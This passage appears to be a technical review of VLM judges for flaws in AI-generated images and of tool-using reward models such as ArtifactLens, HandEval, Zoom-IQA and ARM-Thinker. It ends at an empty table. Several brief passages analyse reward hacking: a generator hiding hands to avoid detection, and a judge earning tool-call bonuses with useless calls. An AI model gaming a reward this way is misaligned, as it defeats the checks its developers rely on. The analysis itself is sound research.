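Burgess and colleagues measure success mainly with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are defective:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. It doesn't directly count defect-free images that are correctly passed, which matters when most of the test images are defective.

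The five benchmarks are SynArtifact, AbHuman, the Human Artifact Dataset (HAD), AIGC Human-Aware 1K and MagicBench. Their images come from generators as old as Stable Diffusion 1 and as recent as FLUX.1. Malformed hands are the most common defect overall. Burgess and colleagues tested on up to 2,500 images from each benchmark. They also tested fine-tuned detectors. The best of these were HADM, trained on HAD, and MagicAssessor, trained on the images that accompany MagicBench.

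The table gives averages over the five benchmarks. The last column is an estimate from precision, recall and the average share of defective images, which is about 68%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 81.7% | 43.5% | 0.560 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 75.5% | 90.6% | 0.817 | 61% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 80.7% | 13.5% | 0.217 | 7% |
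| GPT-4o in ArtifactLens | 76.6% | 86.5% | 0.802 | 55% |
| HADM, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 75.9% | 0.758 | 47% |
| MagicAssessor, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 72.0% | 0.754 | 36% |
| A rule that flags every image | 68% | 100% | 0.81 | 100% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ArtifactLens achieved an F1 8% higher than HADM's, using a tenth of the labelled data by the paper's count. It raised every VLM's F1 by at least 45% compared with a plain prompt. GPT-4o missed almost seven in eight defective images with the plain prompt but performed nearly as well as Gemini in ArtifactLens. Burgess and colleagues conclude that pretrained VLMs already contain the knowledge needed to detect such defects and mainly need better instructions and examples.

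The comparison with fine-tuned detectors gives ArtifactLens an advantage. It takes its list of defects and its labelled examples from each benchmark's own dataset, whereas each fine-tuned detector was trained on one dataset and also tested on others that were labelled differently. HADM scored 0.865 on HAD, the dataset it was trained on, and ArtifactLens with Gemini scored 0.840. On MagicBench, MagicAssessor scored well below ArtifactLens, at 0.754 to 0.849. The evidence that ArtifactLens needs few labels is more convincing. With only 400 labelled images, half of them for validation, it still had an average F1 of 0.744.

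The false alarm rates are a serious weakness. ArtifactLens raised Gemini's recall by 47 percentage points, but it also raised the share of defect-free images wrongly flagged by about 41 points. Flagging every image would give an F1 of about 0.81, almost as high as the best system in the table. The exact false alarm rate is uncertain because the paper also describes the share of defective images as between 50% and 70%. If 60% of the images were defective, the estimated false alarm rate for ArtifactLens with Gemini would fall from 61% to 44%.

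Some of these alarms may be correct, because people disagree about what counts as a defect. When ten people checked 600 images for malformed hands, they identified by majority vote only 61.8% of the hands that the benchmarks labelled as defective. They disagreed most about small, blurred or partly hidden hands and about stylized pictures.

### How much the crops contribute

Burgess and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. Without specialists, the VLM checks the whole image once for all kinds of defects. The table gives F1 on MagicBench.

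| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, plain prompt | 0.579 | 0.173 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Specialists with crops, plain prompts | 0.733 | 0.271 | 0.527 | 0.165 | 0.154 |
| One call, examples and prompt search | 0.834 | 0.742 | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.549 |
| Full system | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.795 | 0.611 | 0.544 |

Examples and prompt search produced most of the improvement. The full system raised F1 by an average of 0.46 across the four commercial models. Specialists and crops contributed 0.12 of this when added first, but only 0.04 when added to a single call that already had examples and an improved prompt. In the latter case, they did not raise F1 for the two smallest models.

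Whether examples or prompt search helps more depends on the model. In a single call, examples alone raised GPT-4o's score from 0.173 to 0.724, while prompt search alone raised it only to 0.252. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from prompt search, which raised its score to 0.712, than from examples, which raised it to 0.558. Pairing examples counterfactually added about 0.036 on average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single call, full-spectrum prompting raised F1 over the five benchmarks from 0.687 to 0.780.

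Cropping may account for only part of the small gain from specialists. Each specialist also gets a narrower question, and the "or" rule gives the system more chances to flag an image. More flags raise F1 on a benchmark where two thirds of the images are defective, even if the crops show the VLM nothing new. To isolate the effect of cropping, Burgess and colleagues would have had to keep the specialists and replace each crop with something uninformative.

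*VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search in crowded scenes, includes such a test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro request crops as usual, but the software returns black images or random parts of the picture. With random parts, the models scored 23.67% and 25.67%, better than without a tool but worse than with the crops they had requested, so closer views helped in that task. ArtifactLens has no comparable test, so its results are good evidence that labelled examples help but weak evidence that zooming does. One of its benchmarks, HAD, stores its images at only 512 pixels, so a crop has little fine detail to enlarge.

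### What the "or" rule does to false alarms

Suppose that there are seven specialists and that each examines three crops, for 21 calls in all. If each call wrongly reports a defect with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance that a sound image gets at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^{21}$$

If each call has a false alarm rate of 1%, the rate for the whole image is about 19%. To keep the whole-image rate at 1%, each call could raise a false alarm only about once in 2,100 times. A rate of 4.4% per call is enough to produce the estimated 61%.

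Real errors are not independent, because every call uses the same VLM and includes the same whole image. If all 21 calls went wrong on the same images, only 1% of defect-free images would trigger a false alarm. The true rate is probably between that and the rate for independent errors, and it rises with the number of people in the image. A defect-free image of ten people would need 70 calls, and with independent errors its chance of a false alarm would be about 51%.

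A filter can tolerate many false alarms if it is easy to generate more images. At a false alarm rate of 19%, a developer who wants to keep 1,000 defect-free images has to generate about 1,235 of them. At its estimated rates, ArtifactLens with Gemini would reject a larger share of defect-free images. If 68% of the images in a collection were defective, as in the benchmarks, the filter would keep 19% of the collection, and about a third of the images it kept would still be defective. It would also reject pictures of crowds more often than portraits of one person, which would skew a training set towards pictures with few people.

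In online training, false alarms affect what the generator learns. In the earlier example of four portraits, only image D has six fingers. Suppose images that pass get a reward of 1 and images that fail get 0. With a false alarm rate of 19% per image, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the three portraits without the defect fails. If only A fails along with D, both get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1, so training discourages A's normal hand as strongly as D's defective one.

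Random errors of this kind mostly slow training down, since they average out over many groups. The link between the number of crops and false alarms is more dangerous, because the generator can exploit it. An image with fewer people and hidden hands needs fewer calls, so it is less likely to fail because of a false alarm. If the detector finds no hands, there are no hand-crop results to combine with "or", and the hand specialist reports no defect. A generator could therefore raise its reward by hiding hands, for example in pockets.

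A yes-or-no reward also gives the same score to an image with one slightly bent finger and an image with five malformed people, and it produces a tie whenever every image in a group fails. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a graded reward, which is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigns to "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic defects. The paper also improves a prompt automatically, using about 200 labelled images, but its judge looks at the whole image once.

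In 202 pairs of one defect-free and one defective image, this reward scored the defect-free image higher in 161, the defective image higher in 39 and both the same in two. A reward based on Grounding DINO, which scores how well the objects match the prompt, gave both images the same score in 143 of these pairs. Hong and colleagues then trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator, with HPS, a reward that predicts human preferences. Adding the defect reward raised the generator's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547.

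The amount of computation also makes ArtifactLens a poor fit for online training. At 21 calls per image, a group of 24 images needs 504 calls, compared with 480 for Kao and colleagues' learned checklist. Each call also includes ten example images, the crop and the original, so judging one portrait requires processing about 250 images. Burgess and colleagues recommend a single call with examples for developers who need to use less computation.

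### HandEval, a scorer for hands only

A developer who cares mainly about hands can instead train a small scorer only on hands. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *HandEval* without asking people to label the training images. They took 40,000 photographs of real hands and made damaged copies by redrawing the hands with HandRefiner, a program for repairing malformed hands. They used three settings of the program's control strength. Low settings distort the hand's structure, while higher settings mostly spoil the skin texture.

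MediaPipe, a hand-tracking program, then located the hands, and software cropped them with a small margin. Wang and colleagues removed hands less than 80 pixels wide or high, which left 24,066 pairs of a real hand and its damaged copy. The damage includes missing, extra, fused and twisted fingers, wrong proportions and unnatural texture. Because each pair shares its pose and background, these pairs come closer to the counterfactual ideal than ArtifactLens's retrieved pairs. But the method probably leaves out some of the worst damage, because hands that MediaPipe cannot recognize are not cropped.

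HandEval is a fine-tuned VLM that receives the crop and keypoints, which are the joint positions estimated by MediaPipe. It learned to answer "good" for real hands and "bad" for damaged ones. Its score is $1 + 4p$, where $p$ is the probability of "good" relative to "bad", so it can take any value from 1 to 5.

To test HandEval, Wang and colleagues had eight people rate the hands in 100 images from ten generators. HandEval's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general quality scorer, DeQA-Score, reached 0.55. HandEval still reached 0.63 without keypoints, so its advantage comes mostly from the crops and the specialized training, whose effects Wang and colleagues did not measure separately. When they averaged the scores for each generator, the correlation rose to 0.86, but this figure is uncertain because there were only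 ten generators.

Wang and colleagues also used HandEval to improve Stable Diffusion XL, an older open image generator. They started from Concept Sliders, a method that trains a small add-on to steer the generator from one description towards its opposite, such as from "poorly drawn hand" to "realistic hand". During training, HandEval scored the hands in sample images, and a score of $q$ added a penalty proportional to $(q-5)^2$.

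The average hand score rose from 2.31 for the original generator to 2.73 with the slider alone and 3.66 with HandEval's feedback. HandEval produced these scores, so a rise was likely even if the generator had only learned to exploit HandEval's errors. The user study is better evidence, though it covered only 40 images per version. People who saw images from all three versions chose the HandEval version as having the best hands in 56.9% of comparisons, the plain slider in 23.9% and the original in 19.2%. *InfinityHuman* (2025) applies the same idea to video, using a reward for hands fine-tuned on 10,000 image pairs.

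When an image has several hands, HandEval averages their scores. An image with three hands at 5 and one at 1 gets a 4, so the average can hide one terrible hand. Flagging the image if any hand looks defective would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms. Using the lowest hand score would preserve the severity of the defect, but that score would also become less reliable as the number of hands grows.

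### Defects outside the list

ArtifactLens and HandEval can only look for the kinds of defect that their developers have named. They can detect the six fingers in the portrait, but not a shadow that falls the wrong way behind a well-formed person. In the tests of ArtifactLens, an image with illegible letters but well-formed human bodies counts as free of defects, because Burgess and colleagues kept only the labels for defects in human bodies.

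*SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of how well VLMs understand visible defects, lists many kinds outside anatomy, including errors in physics, materials, identity, text, symbols and the relations between parts. Some of these have no obvious place to crop. To judge a shadow, for example, a VLM needs to see the object, the shadow and the light source, which may be far apart in the picture. ArtifactLens does supply the whole image with each crop, but none of its specialists has instructions to look at shadows.

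Adding specialists for such defects would also increase false alarms. AIGC Human-Aware 1K alone has 40 labels, so if one specialist per label checked three crops, the system would make 120 calls per image. If each call independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would flag about 70% of images without defects. Burgess and colleagues merge rare labels, which reduces the number of calls.

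The ArtifactLens paper also tests its methods on other kinds of defect, but with only the labelled examples and prompt search, not the specialists or crops. The table gives F1 scores.

| Target | Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed animals | 0.488 | 0.676 | 0.352 | 0.612 |
| Implausible interactions between objects | 0.456 | 0.531 | 0.229 | 0.454 |
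| Misshapen objects | 0.401 | 0.403 | 0.230 | 0.364 |

The improvement is largest for animals, whose anatomy has much in common with human anatomy. Gemini hardly improved on misshapen objects, although the paper prints a gain of 0.076 beside that score. Each row required new labelled images, so although the experiment shows that developers can repeat the procedure for another kind of defect, it doesn't show that a judge adapted to hands will notice a misshapen chair. Objects vary far more in shape than bodies do, which may be why ten examples of misshapen objects help so little in judging another.

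## Quality raters that choose their own crops: Zoom-IQA and Q-DeepSight

ArtifactLens enlarges only the body parts its detector searches for, so it never zooms in on a misshapen chair. Zoom-IQA and Q-DeepSight, both published in 2026, choose their own crops and could in principle enlarge anything in the picture. They come from image quality assessment, where models predict the average rating a group of people would give an image. Researchers in this field have worked mostly with photographs, whose usual flaws are blur, noise and compression damage.

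### Two measures of agreement with people

The Pearson linear correlation coefficient (PLCC) measures how close the points lie to a straight line when a model's scores $x_i$ are plotted against the human averages $y_i$:

$$\text{PLCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all images. The Spearman rank correlation coefficient (SRCC) applies the same formula to the ranks of the images, so only their order counts. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when there is none. In this example, two raters score five images:

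| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | PLCC | SRCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | | |
| Rater A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Rater B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Rater A ranks the images correctly but gives the first four nearly the same score. Rater B stays close to the human scores but swaps images 3 and 4. A rater that scored every image one point too high would still get 1 on both measures.

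### Q-DeepSight: up to three crops before a rating

*Q-DeepSight* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a sequence of actions. Its model, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, starts with the whole image and writes an analysis. At any point it can give the coordinates of a box, and software then cuts out that region and adds its pixels to the context. As the model continues writing, it can draw on the original image, its earlier text and every crop so far. It can request at most three crops before it gives a score.

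The training data contain a human rating for each photograph but no labels showing where to look. The model learns this through GRPO, which here trains the judge and not an image generator. It writes eight analyses of the same image, and those with more accurate ratings become more likely. Apart from a small constant, the reward is

$$R = e^{-k(\hat{y} - y)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's rating, $y$ is the human average and $k$ sets how strict the reward is. During training, $k$ rises from 5 to 25. The table shows what this does to four analyses with different errors.

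| Error of the rating | Reward at $k=5$ | Reward at $k=25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Early in training, the reward for an error of 0.3 is slightly above the group's average, so training reinforces the analysis that led to it. Later, the reward for the same error falls below the average, and training discourages that analysis. A second, optional reward encourages the model to use the cropping tool.

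Most tokens in an analysis depend little on the image. To find the ones that depend on it most, Li and colleagues distort the image and measure how much the model's prediction for each token changes. Only about 0.5% change strongly. They then train the model on only the 40% of tokens that are most sensitive to the image, which shortened the analyses and reduced the time per image from 2.13 to 1.36 seconds. Q-Insight, a quality rater that reasons in text without crops, took 0.69 seconds.

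To check whether the model uses its crops, Li and colleagues distorted every crop but left the original image intact. PLCC fell from 0.953 to 0.941 on one set of photographs and from 0.914 to 0.898 on another. The crops therefore influence the rating, although most of the information seems to come from the whole image. But a distorted crop is misleading, so the drop doesn't measure how much an accurate crop helps.

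They also compared the crops with regions that a larger Qwen model had marked as relevant. The crops covered 69% of the marked area in one set and 60% in the other. This is weak evidence that the crops were precise, because a crop of the entire image would cover 100%.

### Zoom-IQA: one crop to settle a doubt

*Zoom-IQA* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows its model worked examples before reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced these examples by assessing photographs from KonIQ, a large collection with human ratings. Each assessment summarizes the image's quality, describes what a better version would look like, lists the flaws and ends with a decision. The comments must refer to specific regions. In the decision, Gemini gives a provisional rating and either stops or requests a crop of a region it is unsure about.

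Two filters remove unreliable examples. In the first, Gemini answers again without the image, using only part of its own text. If its answer barely changes, the image had little influence on it, so the filter removes the example. In the second, another language model checks the text against known properties of the image, such as brightness and sharpness. About 7,000 examples remained for training the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

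The finished model also receives real crops. When it is uncertain, software returns a crop of the region it selects, and the model uses the original image, the crop and its first analysis to write its final rating. When a flaw such as blur affects the whole picture, the model can rate the image without a crop.

The crops are large, covering about 36% of the image on average, or roughly 60% of its width and height. Enlarging such a crop to the size of the original would widen an 84-pixel hand to 140 pixels, so it would take up 25 visual tokens instead of 9. This is a much smaller gain than from the tight crop described earlier. Liang and colleagues found that the crops concentrate on regions that tend to attract people's attention, but these regions are not necessarily defective.

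#### Keeping the scores varied

The reinforcement learning stage rewards Zoom-IQA for using the correct format, rating close to the human average and ranking images in the right order. This kind of training tends to narrow a model's range of answers. VisualQuality-R1, a rater that reasons only in text, is an extreme case. On the KonIQ test images, it gave only about 2% as many distinct scores as there were images, compared with 71% for the human averages rounded to two decimals. A reward model with so few distinct scores would often produce ties.

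Liang and colleagues try to prevent this with a regularizer, an extra term that discourages certain changes during training. For each numerical token $i$ in the model's answers, they calculate

$$c_i = \left(\log \pi_i - \overline{\log \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \overline{A}\right)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token, $A_i$ is its advantage and the bars mark averages over the batch. The value is high when a number was already likely and also led to a high reward, so an ordinary update would make it more likely still. The regularizer selects the 2% of these tokens with the highest values and penalizes changes to their probabilities. It raised PLCC on KonIQ from 0.908 to 0.932 but lowered it from 0.683 to 0.665 on KADID, a set of artificially distorted images.

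The human ratings also include few very good or very bad scores. To correct for this, Liang and colleagues train the model first on the original mix and then show it images with the rare ratings more and more often. This raised PLCC on all seven test sets, with the largest gain on KADID, from 0.665 to 0.701.

Fifteen annotators ranked explanations from three models for 30 images, and they clearly preferred Zoom-IQA's. On the KonIQ images, its average rank was 1.11, compared with 2.31 for the next best model, VisualQuality-R1.

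### Better on photographs, level on generated images

The table gives PLCC and SRCC for models that were all trained on KonIQ ratings. DeQA-Score, which also appeared in the HandEval comparison, gives a score without reasoning.

| Test set | DeQA-Score | Q-Insight | Zoom-IQA | Q-DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ, photographs | 0.953 / 0.941 | 0.918 / 0.895 | 0.938 / 0.922 | 0.953 / 0.942 |
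| SPAQ, photographs | 0.895 / 0.896 | 0.903 / 0.903 | 0.902 / 0.900 | 0.905 / 0.906 |
| LIVE-Wild, photographs | 0.892 / 0.879 | 0.870 / 0.839 | 0.887 / 0.870 | 0.914 / 0.891 |
| KADID, artificial distortions | 0.694 / 0.687 | 0.702 / 0.702 | 0.701 / 0.700 | 0.722 / 0.748 |
| CSIQ, artificial distortions | 0.787 / 0.744 | 0.685 / 0.640 | 0.797 / 0.754 | 0.843 / 0.806 |
| PIPAL, damage from image processing | 0.472 / 0.478 | 0.458 / 0.435 | 0.468 / 0.465 | 0.510 / 0.502 |
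| AGIQA, AI-generated images | 0.809 / 0.729 | 0.816 / 0.766 | 0.816 / 0.765 | 0.815 / 0.757 |

Q-DeepSight matches or beats the other models on photographs and clearly leads on damaged images. Part of its lead over Zoom-IQA may come from its newer base model. On AI-generated images, neither cropping model beats Q-Insight, which doesn't use crops. When both were also trained to name distortions, Q-DeepSight scored 0.822 / 0.768 on AGIQA and Q-Insight scored 0.811 / 0.764. AGIQA dates from 2023, so its images come from generators that are several years old.

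The cropping models are slower than text-only raters, but the difference is far smaller than one would expect from the 21 calls ArtifactLens makes for a portrait. Q-DeepSight took about twice as long as Q-Insight. With faster serving software, Zoom-IQA took 0.068 seconds per photograph and Q-Insight took 0.047.

### What the crops add

Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of cropping, so the Q-DeepSight paper also compares its model with a version that reasons only in text. Both versions in this table had the additional training on distortions.

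| Test set | Text only, PLCC / SRCC | With crops, PLCC / SRCC |
|---|---|---|
| KonIQ, photographs | 0.939 / 0.926 | 0.949 / 0.936 |
| LIVE-Wild, photographs | 0.900 / 0.877 | 0.914 / 0.893 |
| CSIQ, artificial distortions | 0.882 / 0.846 | 0.893 / 0.847 |
| KADID, artificial distortions | 0.768 / 0.792 | 0.754 / 0.772 |

Crops raised PLCC by 0.010 to 0.014 on three datasets and lowered it by 0.014 on KADID. Averaged over all four, PLCC rose by 0.005 and SRCC by 0.002. Li and colleagues attribute the drop on KADID to its distortions, most of which affect the whole image, and argue that crops help more when damage is local. This is plausible, but they did not sort the test images by whether the damage was local. The comparison also includes no AI-generated images.

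They report much higher correlations for a combination of the two versions, such as a PLCC of 0.967 on KonIQ. To get this figure, they chose for each image whichever rating was closer to the human average, which a judge in actual use wouldn't know. Averaging the two ratings gave 0.947, slightly lower than with crops alone.

The evidence from Zoom-IQA is less direct, because Liang and colleagues compared its learned crops with centre crops rather than with no crops. Learned crops reached a PLCC of 0.938 on KonIQ and 0.797 on CSIQ, while centre crops reached 0.898 and 0.743. Choosing the region well is clearly better than using a fixed one. But an irrelevant crop can distract a model, so the centre crop may have done worse than no crop.

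Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *IQA-T1*, object that a model may misread a crop as easily as the original image, since both are just pixels. Their rater calls tools that make particular kinds of damage visible, for example by mapping the noise or frequencies in the image. Compared with empty placeholders, these maps raised PLCC on all seven test sets, by 0.093 on CSIQ and 0.072 on KonIQ, but the smallest gain, 0.023, was on AI-generated images. That makes sense if the flaws people dislike in generated images have little to do with noise or sharpness. A noise map would not reveal a sixth finger with normal skin texture, for example.

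### When a crop comes to mean a flaw

Crops should help most when the damage is small and local. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for this case, Vista-Bench, in *Q-Probe*, a separate project from Q-DeepSight. They added blur, compression damage or mosaic patterns to small, richly textured regions of photographs with more than 4K resolution. Six specialists rated the results, deducting more for damage to important parts such as faces. Q-Probe, which can crop, reached an SRCC of 0.801, compared with 0.517 for VisualQuality-R1, which sees only the whole image. However, Q-Probe had also trained on images with this kind of local damage.

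If every crop in the training examples shows damage, such a model learns to associate crops with low quality and marks down undamaged regions too. Q-Probe's SRCC was 0.578 when it was trained only on crops of damaged regions. Adding crops of undamaged regions, including backgrounds that the photographer had deliberately left out of focus, raised it to 0.801. A judge trained only on crops of malformed hands could likewise flag normal hands as malformed.

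Q-Probe's training also rewarded placing crops over the damage, which increased SRCC from 0.778 to 0.801. This reward requires labels for the damaged regions, which ordinary rating datasets don't have. For generated portraits, a developer could get such labels by adding defects deliberately, as HandEval does when it redraws real hands.

### Why a good rating can miss a finger

Neither the Zoom-IQA nor the Q-DeepSight paper tests whether the model finds malformed parts. A high correlation with human ratings is poor evidence that it would. Suppose that a share $p$ of a set of portraits has a malformed finger and that people deduct $d$ points for it. A judge reproduces the human ratings perfectly except that it never deducts anything for fingers. If malformed fingers are equally common in otherwise good and bad portraits, its PLCC is

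$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)d^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings without the deduction. With $\sigma = 0.8$, a fifth of the portraits affected and a deduction of one point, the PLCC is 0.89. That is better than any model in the table achieved on AI-generated images, yet the judge's recall for malformed fingers is zero.

The correlation is so high because the portraits differ a lot in other ways. The images a judge compares in online training are usually more alike. If $\sigma$ is only 0.2, the same judge's PLCC falls to 0.45. A rater's correlation on a varied collection can therefore greatly overstate how well it ranks the images in a GRPO group.

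Zoom-IQA and Q-DeepSight are likely to miss anatomical errors because they learned their ratings from photographs, where blurred hands are common but six-fingered hands are extremely rare. Zoom-IQA's training examples were also produced under instructions to judge technical quality, so it could crop a six-fingered hand, find it sharp and well lit, and raise the rating.

Even a defect that the model detects may have little effect on its rating. In four worked examples in the Zoom-IQA paper, the rating changed by 0 to 0.15 points after the crop.

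### Using the rater to guide restoration

A quality rater's explanation can also guide another model in improving an image. In the Q-DeepSight paper, Li and colleagues gave their model's comments as instructions to Bagel, an image generation and editing model, which then enlarged low-resolution photographs fourfold. MUSIQ, an automatic quality score that needs no original for comparison, rose from 32.0 to 58.9. But the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the result matches the real high-resolution photograph, fell from 25.2 to 20.8 decibels, so the average squared pixel error became about 2.8 times as large. A measure of perceptual similarity to the original also got worse. Li and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off, since sharper restorations often match the original less exactly. It is still a warning about using such a model as a critic, because an image's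 automatic quality score can rise while the image moves further from what it should show.

Q-DeepSight also tested a loop in which its model examined a restored image, wrote instructions for an image editor and then examined the result. Two rounds with the Seedream editor raised the MUSIQ score from 25.8 to 31.0. DiffBIR, a specialized restoration model, scored 38.6 without such a loop.

Liang and colleagues gave Zoom-IQA's explanations to two restoration systems in place of ordinary image descriptions. With SUPIR, a quality score called CLIPIQA rose from 0.618 to 0.677, while the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell slightly, from 21.6 to 21.3 decibels. With DreamClear, the changes were very small. All of these experiments measured the restoration of blurred or low-resolution images, where the editor has to add detail without changing the content. To repair a six-fingered hand, an editor has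 to change the content, and the critic first has to recognize the extra finger.

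## Reward models trained to call tools: ARM-Thinker and VR-Thinker

Zoom-IQA and Q-DeepSight can request crops but have no other tool. ARM-Thinker and VR-Thinker, both from late 2025, are reward models that learn during training when to call a tool and, in ARM-Thinker's case, which one to call. ARM-Thinker compares written answers about images and documents, and VR-Thinker compares generated videos. Neither was built for generated still images, but a tool-using judge of those images would face the same training problem of rewarding useful calls without also rewarding useless ones.

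### How ARM-Thinker reaches a verdict

In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) built their judge on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. In the typical task, the judge receives a question about an image or document and two answers, and has to pick the better one. It writes down what it needs to find out, calls one tool and reads the output. It repeats these steps until it gives a verdict instead of calling another tool.

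It has three groups of tools:

- The crop and zoom tool takes the name of an image and the coordinates of a box. It widens any box less than 28 pixels across, the width of one visual token, and can double the size of very small crops.
- Two document tools retrieve pages. One uses CLIP to find up to five pages that match a written query and joins them side by side, while the other fetches a page by its number.
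- Nineteen text checks test whether an answer meets a formal requirement, such as a word limit or a fixed number of decimal places, and return true or false.

The judge also has a simple memory in which every answer and image has a short name. New crops go into memory under their own names, so the judge can refer to them later or crop them again.

Training such a judge requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For general questions, Ding and colleagues used LLaVA-Critic, an existing collection of comparisons. For each group of tools, they took questions with known answers from another dataset and had GPT-4o-mini write a plausible but flawed alternative to each answer. They removed pairs whose answers were too similar and pairs that the untrained model judged correctly in all five attempts.

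Stronger VLMs then judged the remaining pairs with the tools. Ding and colleagues kept only the trajectories (complete records of thoughts and tool calls) that had the right format, a correct verdict and, for the tool tasks, a working call. The first round of training used about 40,000 general comparisons, 4,000 examples for cropping, 1,000 for text checks and 1,000 for page retrieval. The paper claims that the judge learned to use tools without explicit supervision, which is hard to reconcile with these examples.

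### The two-stage reward

Two stages of reinforcement learning with GRPO follow. The reward has up to four parts: $R_f$ for the correct format, $R_{try}$ for trying a tool, $R_a$ for a correct verdict and $R_{succ}$ for a successful tool call with a correct verdict. The table lists the main cases. Its advantages are calculated for a group with one trajectory per case, using the invented weights $R_f = 0.5$, $R_{try} = 0.2$, $R_a = 1$ and $R_{succ} = 0.3$.

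| What the judge did | Stage 1 reward | Stage 2 reward | Stage 1 advantage | Stage 2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful call, correct verdict | $R_f + R_{try}$ | $R_f + R_a + R_{succ}$ | +1.00 | +1.25 |
| No call, correct verdict | $R_f$ | $R_f + R_a$ | −1.00 | +0.69 |
| Call, wrong verdict | $R_f + R_{try}$ | $R_f + R_{try}$ | +1.00 | −0.79 |
| No call, wrong verdict | $R_f$ | $R_f$ (assumed) | −1.00 | −1.16 |

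The published formula for the second stage omits the last case, so the reward for that case is an assumption. The first stage ignores whether the verdict is correct and discourages any verdict given without a tool call, because its only purpose is to get the model to try its tools. The second stage mainly rewards correctness but still adds a small bonus for tool calls.

One of the paper's examples asks for the zip code where a consumer complaint form should be sent. One answer gives 89104 and the other 89706. ARM-Thinker identifies the zip code as the main difference and searches the document for "zip code of the address". The tool returns pages 7, 5, 10, 14 and 13. On page 5 the judge finds a mailing address in Carson City, Nevada, with the code 89706, and it picks the second answer. With the weights above, this trajectory would earn 0.7 in the first stage and 1.8 in the second. In the second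 stage, a correct guess without opening the document would earn 1.5, and misreading the page and picking the wrong answer would earn 0.7. The untrained Qwen model had the same tools but didn't use them, and it chose 89104.

Ding and colleagues describe $R_{succ}$ as credit for tool use that directly contributes to a correct verdict. But the formula only counts successful calls, so a judge that already knows the answer can earn the bonus by fetching any page or by making a crop that doesn't change its verdict. GRPO can magnify this incentive. If all four trajectories in a group reach the correct verdict and three include a call, the one without a call gets an advantage of −1.73, however small the bonus is.

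Ding and colleagues compared the two-stage reward with two simpler versions. Rewarding only accuracy and format led the judge to make about 0.7 tool calls per case and reach 77.5% accuracy. A constant bonus for calling a tool raised these figures to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. The two-stage reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls. They conclude that a constant bonus causes tool overuse, but the difference between 1.15 and 1.12 calls is weak evidence for that.

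### How much the tools contribute

ARM-Thinker improved on its base model by an average of 16.2 percentage points over three reward-model benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, answers about images | 50.1 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| RewardBench 2, text only | 47.1 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| ARMBench-VL, judging with tools | 46.1 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
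| Average | 47.8 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The paper claims that ARM-Thinker surpasses GPT-4o. It does so on two of the three benchmarks, but its average is slightly lower.

Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL themselves. It has 1,499 cases: 550 about small details in images, 460 about long documents and 489 about whether an answer follows formal instructions. For the first two kinds, a large Qwen model wrote correct and incorrect answers of similar style and length, so that a judge can't succeed just by picking the longer one. In one case, the answers differ on whether the yellow patterns on a dark red box are fish or crabs.

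Most cases offer two choices, so random guessing would get nearly half right, and the base model did no better. Accuracy rose most, from 45.4% to 73.8%, on formal instructions, where a text check can determine the right answer. It rose from 51.8% to 67.6% on small image details and from 41.1% to 52.4% on documents.

The paper's other main gain is on benchmarks where the model answers questions about high-resolution images instead of judging answers. Its average there rose 9.6 points, from 66.9% to 76.5%, about level with the 76.1% scored by Mini-o3, a specialized visual search model.

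To find out how much of this improvement depends on the tools, Ding and colleagues ran both the base model and ARM-Thinker with tools off and on:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, off | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on | ARM-Thinker, off | ARM-Thinker, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
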